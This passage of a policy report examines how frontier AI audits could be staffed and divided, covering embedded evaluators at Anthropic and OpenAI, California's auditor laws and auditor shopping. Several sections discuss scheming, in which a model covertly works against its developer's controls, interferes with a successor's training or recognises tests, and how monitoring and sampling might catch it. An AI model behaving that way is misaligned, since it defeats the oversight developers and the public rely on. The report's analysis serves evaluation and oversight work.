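Each step up also reduces the number of eligible auditors. A single organisation or small team can do an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 requires an accredited organisation that doesn't depend too heavily on one client, and people who leave a developer must wait before they can audit it. At AAL-3, several accredited auditors work for years, and someone other than the developer must pay them.

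Suppose there are 20 frontier developers. AAL-2 audits of all 20 would cost at least $20 million in total. If only the five leading developers had AAL-2 audits and the other 15 had AAL-1 audits at $450,000 each, the total would be about $12 million. Auditors would have much less work, but they would have to rely largely on what those 15 companies told them about what happens outside the audited model.

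The cut-off between the levels could also cause problems. As an illustration, Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-2 for companies that have produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the past year. A company that always trails by four months would get the lighter audit, although its newest model might be as capable as one that needed the deeper audit four months earlier. A cut-off based on absolute capability would avoid this, but more companies would cross it every year.

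### One audit for many customers

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) allows EU financial firms that use the same technology company to pool their audits, either by examining the company together or by appointing someone to do it for them. A bank that runs critical services on a cloud company's computers must have the right to audit that company. If every bank did so separately, the cloud company would have to answer the same questions again and again.

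Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has described one of these pooled audits. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a non-profit association of European financial institutions, audited AWS from February to December 2024, with all the fieldwork done on site at two locations in Europe and North America. AWS has said the group has more than 50 member institutions. According to BrightTALK's *Pooled audits*, participants agree on the scope, the method and how to compensate those who do the work.

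Suppose 50 banks use the same cloud company, and each would need 100 working days to audit it separately, or 5,000 days in all. A thorough joint audit might take 600 days, and each bank might spend another 20 checking that it covered the services the bank uses. That would reduce the total to 1,600 days, and the cloud company's staff would host only one team, but any weakness that team overlooked would go undetected by all 50 banks.

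The EU rules limit how far a bank can rely on other people's work, and the bank remains responsible whichever method it uses. Over time, it must not rely solely on certificates or on audit reports that the provider supplies. It must check that these documents are up to date and cover the systems it depends on, and keep a contractual right to audit the provider.

Pooling has not ended the duplication. FINOS's *Common Cloud Controls* (2026) complains that different teams in finance still ask the same questions in different formats. (FINOS, an industry foundation, promotes a shared set of controls as the answer.)

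Pooling audits would free few evaluators today, because frontier developers don't face 50 separate audits. It could still prevent duplicate testing if the AI Office, the White House and large customers all accepted the same test. Banks and hospitals that use a model could also jointly commission an audit of its developer, so that the auditor would not depend on the developer for its fee. The audit would have to be much faster than the AWS audit, which took about ten months, because a developer can release several models in that time.

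### Duties along the supply chain

The EU AI Act divides duties among the company that makes a general-purpose model, the company that builds a system on it and the organisation that uses the system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the model's maker is best placed to deal with some risks, such as the model revealing sensitive training data. If 500 companies build on one model and each spends ten days testing for this, the work takes 5,000 days in total. The total falls to 600 days if the maker spends 100 days testing and each company spends one day reviewing the results.

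A model's maker can't test everything, because it doesn't know which tools a builder will connect to the model or what the finished system will be allowed to do. Suppose a small software company turns a general office assistant into a system that screens job applicants. Under the Act as amended in 2026, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties that come with that role. The assistant's original provider must help it comply by supplying technical documents, describing known failures and giving it access for testing.

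However, the original provider can avoid these duties if it has clearly stated that nobody should adapt the assistant into a high-risk system. The small company then has to assess a system without any right to the information it needs. The split spares the model's maker and its auditors from examining every product built on the model. It leaves more of the work to the companies building those products, which often know less about AI and must largely trust the maker's assurances.

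### Dividing the audit of one frontier model

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* also estimates the staff needed for each task in auditing a single model. The table uses the low end of forecasts made in early 2024 for a highly critical model one to three years later, and counts four weeks as a month. The division of labour is illustrative and assumes that the private auditor checks a fifth of the developer's work and that project management takes twice as long because three organisations have to cooperate.

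| Task | Person-months if one auditor does everything | Who does it after the split | Person-months left for the private auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document the company's procedures, the training data and the model | 3.75 | Developer | 0.75 |
| Run standard benchmarks | 0.75 | Developer | 0.15 |
| Have weapons specialists probe the model | 10 | Public body | 0 |
| Try to draw out deception and other dangerous behaviour | 10 | Public body | 0 |
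| Study how people use the model and how it affects society | 20 | Private auditor | 20 |
| Test cybersecurity | 2 | Private auditor | 2 |
| Judge the evidence | 4.5 | Private auditor | 4.5 |
| Manage the project | 3.25 | Private auditor | 6.5 |
| Total | 54.25 | | 33.9 |

Without the split, one audit would take METR's entire August staff of 35 about six weeks. The split reduces the private auditor's work by more than a third. The developer takes on 4.5 person-months and the public body 20, so the three organisations together do slightly more work than a single auditor would.

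The developer's paperwork and benchmarks make little difference to the auditor's workload. The largest remaining task is studying users and society. If the developer did that as well, and the auditor checked a fifth of it, the auditor's total would fall to about 18 person-months. But the developer would then be investigating whether its own product is addictive, and it has a strong commercial interest in the answer.

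At the high end of the estimates, the same tasks would take more than 450 person-months, because each of the four hardest kinds of test might need 10 to 100 people for a month. The totals exaggerate the range, since all the tasks are unlikely to hit their highest or lowest estimates together. If six companies each released four models a year, the public body's share would require 40 to 400 full-time staff.

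### Who is answerable when the work is shared?

When several parties each do part of a job, it may be impossible to hold any of them responsible for the result. Scholars call this the "many-hands problem", and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make it worse because several companies shape what an agent does and none of them fully understands or controls the risk.

Suppose an employer's system for screening job applicants starts rejecting older people after an outside supplier updates the tool that reads CVs. The model's maker had tested the model without that tool, the software company relied on the maker's documents, the employer followed the instructions, and an auditor had examined the version before the update. Each can say it did its part. The tool's supplier may have no direct duty under the AI Act, which relies mainly on contracts to make such suppliers cooperate. Responsibility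 can also be unclear within audits. The documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed often didn't make clear who led a joint audit.

The usual solution is to name one accountable party for each task. That party may pay someone else to do the work but remains accountable for it. A bank in a pooled audit is still responsible for overseeing its cloud provider, and in an AAL-2 audit a lead auditor coordinates the subcontractors and takes responsibility. For the screening system, the software company could be accountable for retesting after every change to a tool, and the employer for monitoring whom the system rejects.

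This works only if the accountable party has the means to do its job. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies can have formal duties without the information or technical control they need to meet them. However many testers it hires, the software company can't retest after an update it hasn't heard about, so its contract should oblige the supplier to announce changes in advance and let the company refuse them.

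The named tasks also don't cover some risks. If agents from several companies interact, no single company has the records to reconstruct what happened. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body start by pooling the information that companies already report under the Act. Staff would have to read it, and if the AI Office took this on, it would add to the work of an office that they already consider understaffed.

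The lead auditor of a frontier model could be accountable for the whole list of tasks as well as its own share. In its published conclusion, it would state who tested what and which risks nobody tested. If the public body had no time for the weapons tests, for example, readers would know that those tests had not been done and who was supposed to do them.

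## Do partnerships and embedded teams add capacity?

A lead auditor who has to negotiate access separately for every model spends part of each audit on contracts and security checks. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work on their premises for weeks or months at a time. Embedded evaluators are those with access close to an employee's, which not everyone in these programmes has. Evaluators and government institutes have also begun to share methods, which might save work even where no one is embedded.

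### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person team from METR employee-like access. The team received company computers and workspace. They can use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

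OpenAI signed four agreements a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the partners as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, mostly to find out what the models could do. The new agreements also cover how it trains and monitors them.

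| Arrangement | Task and duration | Access | Publishing and redaction | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff, ongoing | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | No cash; free use of models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Test models and safeguards; investment plans cover five years | Less than METR has | More limited than METR's rights | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion |
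| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; look for models that work against their developer | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material | Apollo's general policy is to charge market rates, whatever it finds |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings | Resembles contract work, in Mowshowitz's view |
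| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, perhaps, test its monitoring | Saved versions of the model and records from that run | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential material | METR takes no cash from developers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; review OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including their written reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | No payment; OpenAI covers computing |

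(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

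Evaluators also differ on payment. METR and Transluce refuse cash for this work but accept computing resources. Apollo Research's general policy is to charge fair market value, with no fee that depends on the result, and it bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Refusing payment protects independence, but donors then have to cover salaries, so more assessments don't automatically bring in money for more assessors.

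### Apollo's case for embedding

Apollo Research argues that testing shortly before release can't be enough, because a misaligned model might already have interfered with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model. Test results are also less reliable when a model can recognise the test. Apollo says that testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

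Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out what an embedded team should do with its access. Apollo wants the developer to make specific safety claims, the evaluator to verify or falsify them, and the public to see the result. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if developers ignore the findings when making decisions. Apollo calls the principles a minimal starting point. They draw on auditing in other industries and cover only "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals the developer did not intend.

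Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer's controls.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about doing so, someone would notice.

The OpenAI pilot covers the same four claims, and each needs different evidence. To check the first, Apollo needs training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Only the second is about the kind of tests evaluators usually run before release. The third requires records of what models did when used for work.

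The third claim also shows why access alone isn't enough. Suppose a model made ten attempts at subversion, scattered over a million internal sessions, and the evaluators read 1% of the sessions at random. They would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one attempt. With a hundred attempts, the chance would be 63%. Six people can't read a million sessions, so they have to rely on monitoring software to pick out suspicious ones and then check the software too, which is presumably why the fourth claim is on the list.

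Apollo would gain work if developers accepted its argument, but its reasons for early access are still good. GovAI, which doesn't sell evaluations, reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that developers begin hosting embedded assessments now, starting with monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and model alignment.

### What embedding does to the workload

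Standing access lets a team avoid repeating its setup for each assessment. Suppose a team needs four weeks to agree terms, pass security checks and learn a company's systems, and another eight to carry out an assessment. In 48 working weeks, it can do four assessments if it repeats the setup each time, or five with four weeks left over if it sets up only once.

METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests that deep access can also serve more than one purpose. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October, or about 27 person-weeks in all. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. This work produced both an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving and METR's *Review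 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Two separate projects would probably have repeated some of the interviews and data review. METR hasn't said what they would have cost, though, and most of the work came before the October announcement, so this case is better evidence for deep access than for permanent access.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the labour needed to do this everywhere. GovAI wants assessments to be continuous, with a detailed report at least every quarter. If each report took 27 person-weeks, quarterly reports on the six companies that signed the White House Accord would need about 16 people working 200 days a year. Covering all three of GovAI's areas in that depth would need nearly 50 people, well above METR's August headcount of 35. Later reports on the same company should take less time. But Apollo plans to have six people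 at OpenAI for four months to write two reports, which is considerably more labour per report if all six work full-time.

A team that follows a training run can also raise a problem while there is still time to retrain the model. Near release, the team would have to check only what had changed, which would ease the rush even if the total hours didn't fall.

However, embedding ties scarce people to one company. The six METR staff with access to Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's August headcount, and if they can't leave when another developer has an incident, METR loses some of the benefit of a shared queue. Developers may make this worse. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), measures under discussion in October included barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR would need a separate team for each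 developer if the bar applied to individuals, and would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI if it applied to whole organisations. Another proposal would have the developer's employees watch the evaluators as they work, which would take up staff time on both sides.

Apollo Research argues instead for specialists who work across companies. Although a developer will always know its own training runs better than an outsider can, recognising how scheming emerges takes different skills. An outside organisation can gather people who have those skills and spread their work over several developers. Apollo adds that this works only if outside assessment becomes normal practice, because a single cooperative developer can't keep such a group busy. Banning the specialists from working for rival developers would remove much of the saving from sharing them.

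Anthropic's partnership with Accenture is the clearest case of an arrangement meant to bring in more people. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, about 27 times what METR thought its three main lines of work could use in 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, so Anthropic is drawing on staff outside the small group of non-profit evaluators. However, Anthropic may spend part of its share on its own staff and systems, and neither company can hire experienced evaluators who have yet to be trained. Anthropic also concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and until there is, the developer's money will shape which kinds of evaluation grow.

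### Sharing methods and tests

Evaluators can save effort without embedding by agreeing on terms and methods once. The AI Evaluator Forum, which published the September open letter, has a standard called AEF-1 for the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to describe its conditions at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, each can start negotiations from an existing list instead of drafting its own, and readers can compare one company's terms with another's. The forum also asks developers to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ. A second team could then examine the disputed question instead of repeating the whole assessment.

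In its trial risk assessment, METR applied one process to four companies within the same four weeks. It had to design the process only once and can use it again.

Governments share methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes. The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives them common guidance, beginning with how to define an evaluation's objective and choose the tests. Canada's industry department (ISED) has proposed reporting principles in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, partly so that evaluators can compare results and coordinate. The network's members have also tested models together. In a 2025 exercise, institutes from several countries checked models' safeguards in ten languages. Any one of them would have struggled to find enough speakers on its own.

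Institutes could save time by sharing tests. If a test takes 100 days to build and 20 to run, five institutes that each build their own will need 600 days in total. If one builds it and all five run it, they will need 200. But nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much time joint government tests save, and coordination takes time too. Institutes that share a test also share its faults. If the scoring is wrong, all five will get the same wrong answer and may take their agreement as confirmation.

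### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks the November agreements don't fulfil that promise, though he welcomes them because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody was forcing it to act. He also points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

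NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes some of the differences. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

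A narrow scope has one advantage for a small team. Six people with access to everything would still have to choose what to examine, and a fixed list of claims makes them more likely to finish. But the developer has a large say in what goes on the list. Von Arx values conversations with employees because evaluators learn from them what they have missed. A team that can't have such conversations may complete its list without learning that the list omitted an important question.

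### Access without evidence that others can use

Outsiders learn little from an evaluator's access if the evaluator can't show them what it saw. METR could share its main conclusions about risk at Anthropic but not most of the evidence behind them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. At OpenAI, Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, so Apollo may have to do extra work to prove something it already knows.

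These limits waste capacity. Another evaluator can't check or build on evidence it has never seen, so it has to gather its own. The evaluator's staff also spend time negotiating redactions. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers can't develop standards if they have to rely on private judgments. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable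 tests matter alongside access.

A redacted report is still useful because its readers get a conclusion from someone who saw the evidence and can say how much the redactions affect it. Transluce's full findings will also go to a board committee that can act on them. But the public has to take more on trust, which makes the evaluator's independence more important.

### Capture, staffing and authority

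People who share an office with the staff they assess may come to think like them, or soften criticism to keep the relationship pleasant. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was too close to Anthropic to begin with. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and also regards free tokens as a financial benefit, since they are the main product AI companies sell.

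METR's published work is the best reply to the concern about capture. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the design of a staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In November, it thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish either finding. However, METR agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, so neither review shows what would happen if METR thought Anthropic should stop using a model.

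Rotating the embedded staff would weaken personal ties, but it would use up some of the time embedding saves. In the earlier example, a new team would need four weeks to get started. If the team changed every six months, the embedded staff could do five assessments a year with no slack. Using several organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, offers some protection without rotation, though it needs more evaluators from the start.

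Gyges's objection about staffing is harder to answer. Only some of METR's staff evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. An evaluator doesn't need thousands of people to test a few specific claims, and the equivalent of two and a half people produced a substantial assessment in eleven weeks. But such a team could not record most of what Anthropic does, let alone oversee it continuously. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the evaluators are less well staffed than that comparison suggests.

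It also overstates their authority. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. The embarrassment of doing so after such a public commitment gives METR some protection, but a company facing a serious finding might accept it. A legal right of access, like the one notified bodies have in Europe, would solve this problem without requiring more evaluators, but the shortage of evaluators would remain.

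## Can new auditors be recruited without lowering the standard?

A legal right of access would let METR's six embedded staff see more at Anthropic, but there would still be only six of them. Extra evaluators will have to come from organisations that now do other work. Brundage and colleagues treat this recruitment as one of the field's main tasks, provided fast growth doesn't reduce quality. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched a non-profit institute that calls for independent safety audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

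AI auditing has little established practice to build on. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes checks on more ordinary AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

### Who could do the work?

| Candidate | What it has | What it lacks |
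| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting and consulting firms | Many staff, practice in gathering evidence, professional rules on independence | Enough people who can judge a test of a model; sometimes distance from developers whose products they help to sell |
| Defence contractors and research institutes | Staff with security clearances, secure premises | Experience of consumer harms; some contractors also build products on the models they would test |
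| Security testers | Practice in attacking systems and reporting flaws | Methods for detecting a model that hides its aims |
| Universities | Specialists in most subjects, freedom to publish | Speed, secure facilities, teams that stay together |
| Insurers | Their own money at stake, power to refuse cover | Records of past AI losses, technical staff |
| Independent researchers | Few ties to developers | Access, steady income, legal protection |

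None of these candidates could take over a whole frontier audit soon, but they could do parts of it. In the earlier example of a divided audit, the private auditor had 33.9 person-months of work left. University researchers could study how people use the model and how it affects society (20 person-months). Security testers could do the cybersecurity tests (2 person-months), and a consulting firm could check the documents and manage the project (7.25). That would leave the experienced evaluator less than five person-months of work, mostly judging the evidence. The tests for weapons risk and deception, which that example gave to a public body, would still need people with rare skills.

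The Council on Foreign Relations suggests a similar combination. It would pair an institution such as RAND, which has decades of experience in classified research, with a civil rights non-profit such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

Independent researchers can also be blunter than evaluators who rely on developers for access. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research writes that the organisation doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be unwelcome but would not threaten its survival.

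### California's two laws

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI, *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026). CalMatters, a California news organisation, publishes both texts. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 creates a more selective status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

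| Question | AB 1405: registration | SB 813: designation as an IVO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may enter? | Any person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI for someone else | AI auditors with demonstrated expertise, including universities and non-profits |
| What must an applicant supply? | Business details, any accreditations, the laws it audits under, a written procedure and the standards it applies | Its qualifications, the tests and methods it proposes to use, and evidence that it meets the agency's criteria |
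| May the client pay? | Yes, reasonable compensation | Yes, at market rates, if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Who removes a bad auditor? | The agency, after written notice and a chance to put things right or contest the removal | The agency, under procedures it has yet to write |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit from 1 January 2029 | No, and developers need not hire an IVO |
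| When must the scheme be ready? | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

Auditors can register without passing an exam or having a minimum amount of experience. The law requires an auditor to assign people who together have the skills an audit needs, but the agency doesn't have to test them beforehand. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may investigate. It can remove an auditor who broke the rules and refer the case to the attorney general. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections, so a careless auditor with satisfied clients could stay on the register for years.

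The agency has more guidance for deciding whether to suspend an IVO. Its procedures must take account of departures from appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence.

Both laws define a covered audit narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish would probably count, but a test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus might not, so an evaluator that ran only such tests might not have to register.

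AB 1405 has a separate route for accountants, under which a licensed accountant who follows the profession's own standards automatically satisfies the rules on independence and report content. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This route makes entry easy for firms with thousands of staff, and they already answer to a regulator that can take away their licences. But an accounting regulator may not be able to tell whether someone tested a language model poorly.

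Legislators also relaxed the rules on changing jobs. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit. Someone who has left a developer must still wait 12 months before auditing anything there in which they had a material role, but may audit its competitors immediately. The longer ban would have discouraged skilled people who hope to work for a developer later, but without it an auditor could apply for a job with a client right after giving it a favourable report.

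AB 1405 requires each audit report to list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access available. But the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. If the agency collected annual totals from these lists, it could see whether the shortage of auditors or the shortage of access was worse.

SB 813 gives developers little reason to hire the organisations it creates. Early drafts would have given a company with certified AI a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators first weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then dropped the presumption. Under the final text, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but doesn't settle the case. The original defence would have brought new auditors more paying clients, but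 also made a lenient certificate much more valuable.

### What the governor's experts recommended

Newsom convened a group of experts in September, after rejecting a tougher AI law. One question for the group was whether developers should have to host embedded evaluators. The group's members were Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer, and three academics: Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

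The recommendations released on 18 November would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Johnson writes in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) that state officials could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The experts also want the state to be able to limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

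Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation. But the agency doesn't have to publish its criteria for IVOs until January 2028. If legislators made independent testing compulsory in mid-2027, developers might have to hire verified auditors before the state had verified any, a problem Europe has already had. Newsom has ordered agencies to fast-track both auditor laws, which would narrow the gap. Legislators could also start the testing duty a fixed number of months after the agency designates, say, its fifth IVO.

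The workload depends even more on whether the duty covers "all AI companies". Continuous testing of six frontier developers might need a few dozen people. If the duty also covered 2,000 smaller companies, and each needed only ten days of an auditor's time a year, it would take another 100 auditors, each working 200 days a year.

### Accreditation and a supervisor for auditors

Clients can use California's register to see who the auditors are, and accreditation would let them see which ones an authority has found competent. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, supervise them and assign them to audits.

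An accreditor can check an applicant's security, finances and record-keeping quite reliably. Technical competence is harder to check when experts disagree about what a good test looks like. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, says it is still very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An accreditor could test applicants by giving each one a model with known faults, such as a hidden instruction to conceal certain information, and counting how many faults the applicant finds. The accreditor would have to keep changing the faults, or applicants would learn what to look for.

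Accreditors can also be too slow, as European notified bodies found, or approve weak firms, as the Pentagon's inspector general feared. A provisional licence might reduce both risks. A new firm could do its first two or three audits alongside an experienced one and receive full accreditation if the joint work was good. The experienced firm would lose some time, but it would have to train newcomers anyway.

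The usual model for supervising auditors after they enter is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Firms that audit US-listed companies must register with the board. It sets auditing standards, inspects samples of finished audits and can fine or expel a firm. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board, and a levy on listed companies and brokers pays for it.

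In *Financial Assurance*, part of a report on holding AI developers to account, the US government agency NTIA draws on public comments to suggest boards of this kind for AI. These boards could also train auditors. NTIA says the American arrangement for accounting has its critics but has been relatively effective in providing assurance about companies' accounts.

Inspections would fill the main gap in California's register, because a supervisor could find a poor audit without waiting for a complaint. But the inspectors would need to know enough to redo parts of an audit, so the supervisor would be hiring from the same small group as the auditors. The PCAOB employs several hundred people, and Brundage used its size to show how few resources AI assurance has. He was speaking at an event described in the *Congressional Briefing* of Fathom, a non-profit that backed SB 813. A supervisor for AI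 could be much smaller at first. If six auditors each completed ten audits a year, and inspectors spent 15 days on one in five, the inspections would take 180 days, or about one full-time job.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing another kind of body, an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and resembles the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. If there were only one testing body, developers couldn't switch to a more lenient one. But that body would have to do all the testing itself, and developers could keep it small if they controlled its budget.

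### Shopping for a lenient auditor

When developers choose their auditors, recruiting more of them can make bad approvals more likely. Suppose there are four strict auditors, each with a 5% chance of approving a system it should reject. A developer that tries them one after another and keeps the rejections secret has a 19% chance of getting an approval. If easier entry adds eight inexperienced auditors, each with a 25% chance of making the same mistake, the developer's chance rises to 92%.

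If someone else assigns the auditor at random, the chance is 5% with the four strict auditors and 18% with all twelve. In this example, randomly assigning one of the twelve is about as safe as letting developers choose among the four strict ones. Strict entry is still better whichever method is used, but random assignment greatly reduces the harm from letting weaker firms in.

The calculation assumes that auditors make mistakes independently and that a developer is willing to pay for up to twelve audits. In practice the developer wouldn't need that many, because it could ask other companies which firms are lenient, or compare the questions each firm asks before signing a contract. A public record of every auditor a developer has hired, dismissed or failed to reach terms with would make it riskier to search for a lenient auditor.

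Payment can make an auditor lenient even when the developer hasn't shopped around for a lenient one. If a new firm earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, a harsh report could cost it $5 million. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, told CalMatters that evaluators feel this pressure. She quoted them as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (republished by Lost Coast Outpost as *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, 2026). Both California laws forbid some conflicts of interest, but both still let the client choose the auditor, pay it and decline to hire it again.

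| Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor risks by being strict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Developer | Losing the client |
| Developer | Shared fund | Losing the client's future audits, and the fees that come with them |
| Public body | Developer | Little, if the developer can't refuse or delay payment |
| Public body | Shared fund | Little, unless developers control the fund |

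The table suggests that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays. The Federation of American Scientists would change both, with a neutral clearinghouse assigning auditors and industry fees funding them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes Anthropic's call for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against auditor shopping.

Each new auditor the clearinghouse assigns must spend time learning the developer's systems. Assigning one auditor for three years would avoid most of that, provided neither side could end the arrangement early without good reason. The clearinghouse would also have to match auditors' skills to the subject, so for a rare one such as virology it might have only one or two firms to choose from.

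Several American schemes let developers choose their verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot under which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that, under schemes like these, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Connecticut's limit of five makes the verifiers easier to watch, but it also caps the number of newcomers, and a developer could still compare the five before choosing one.

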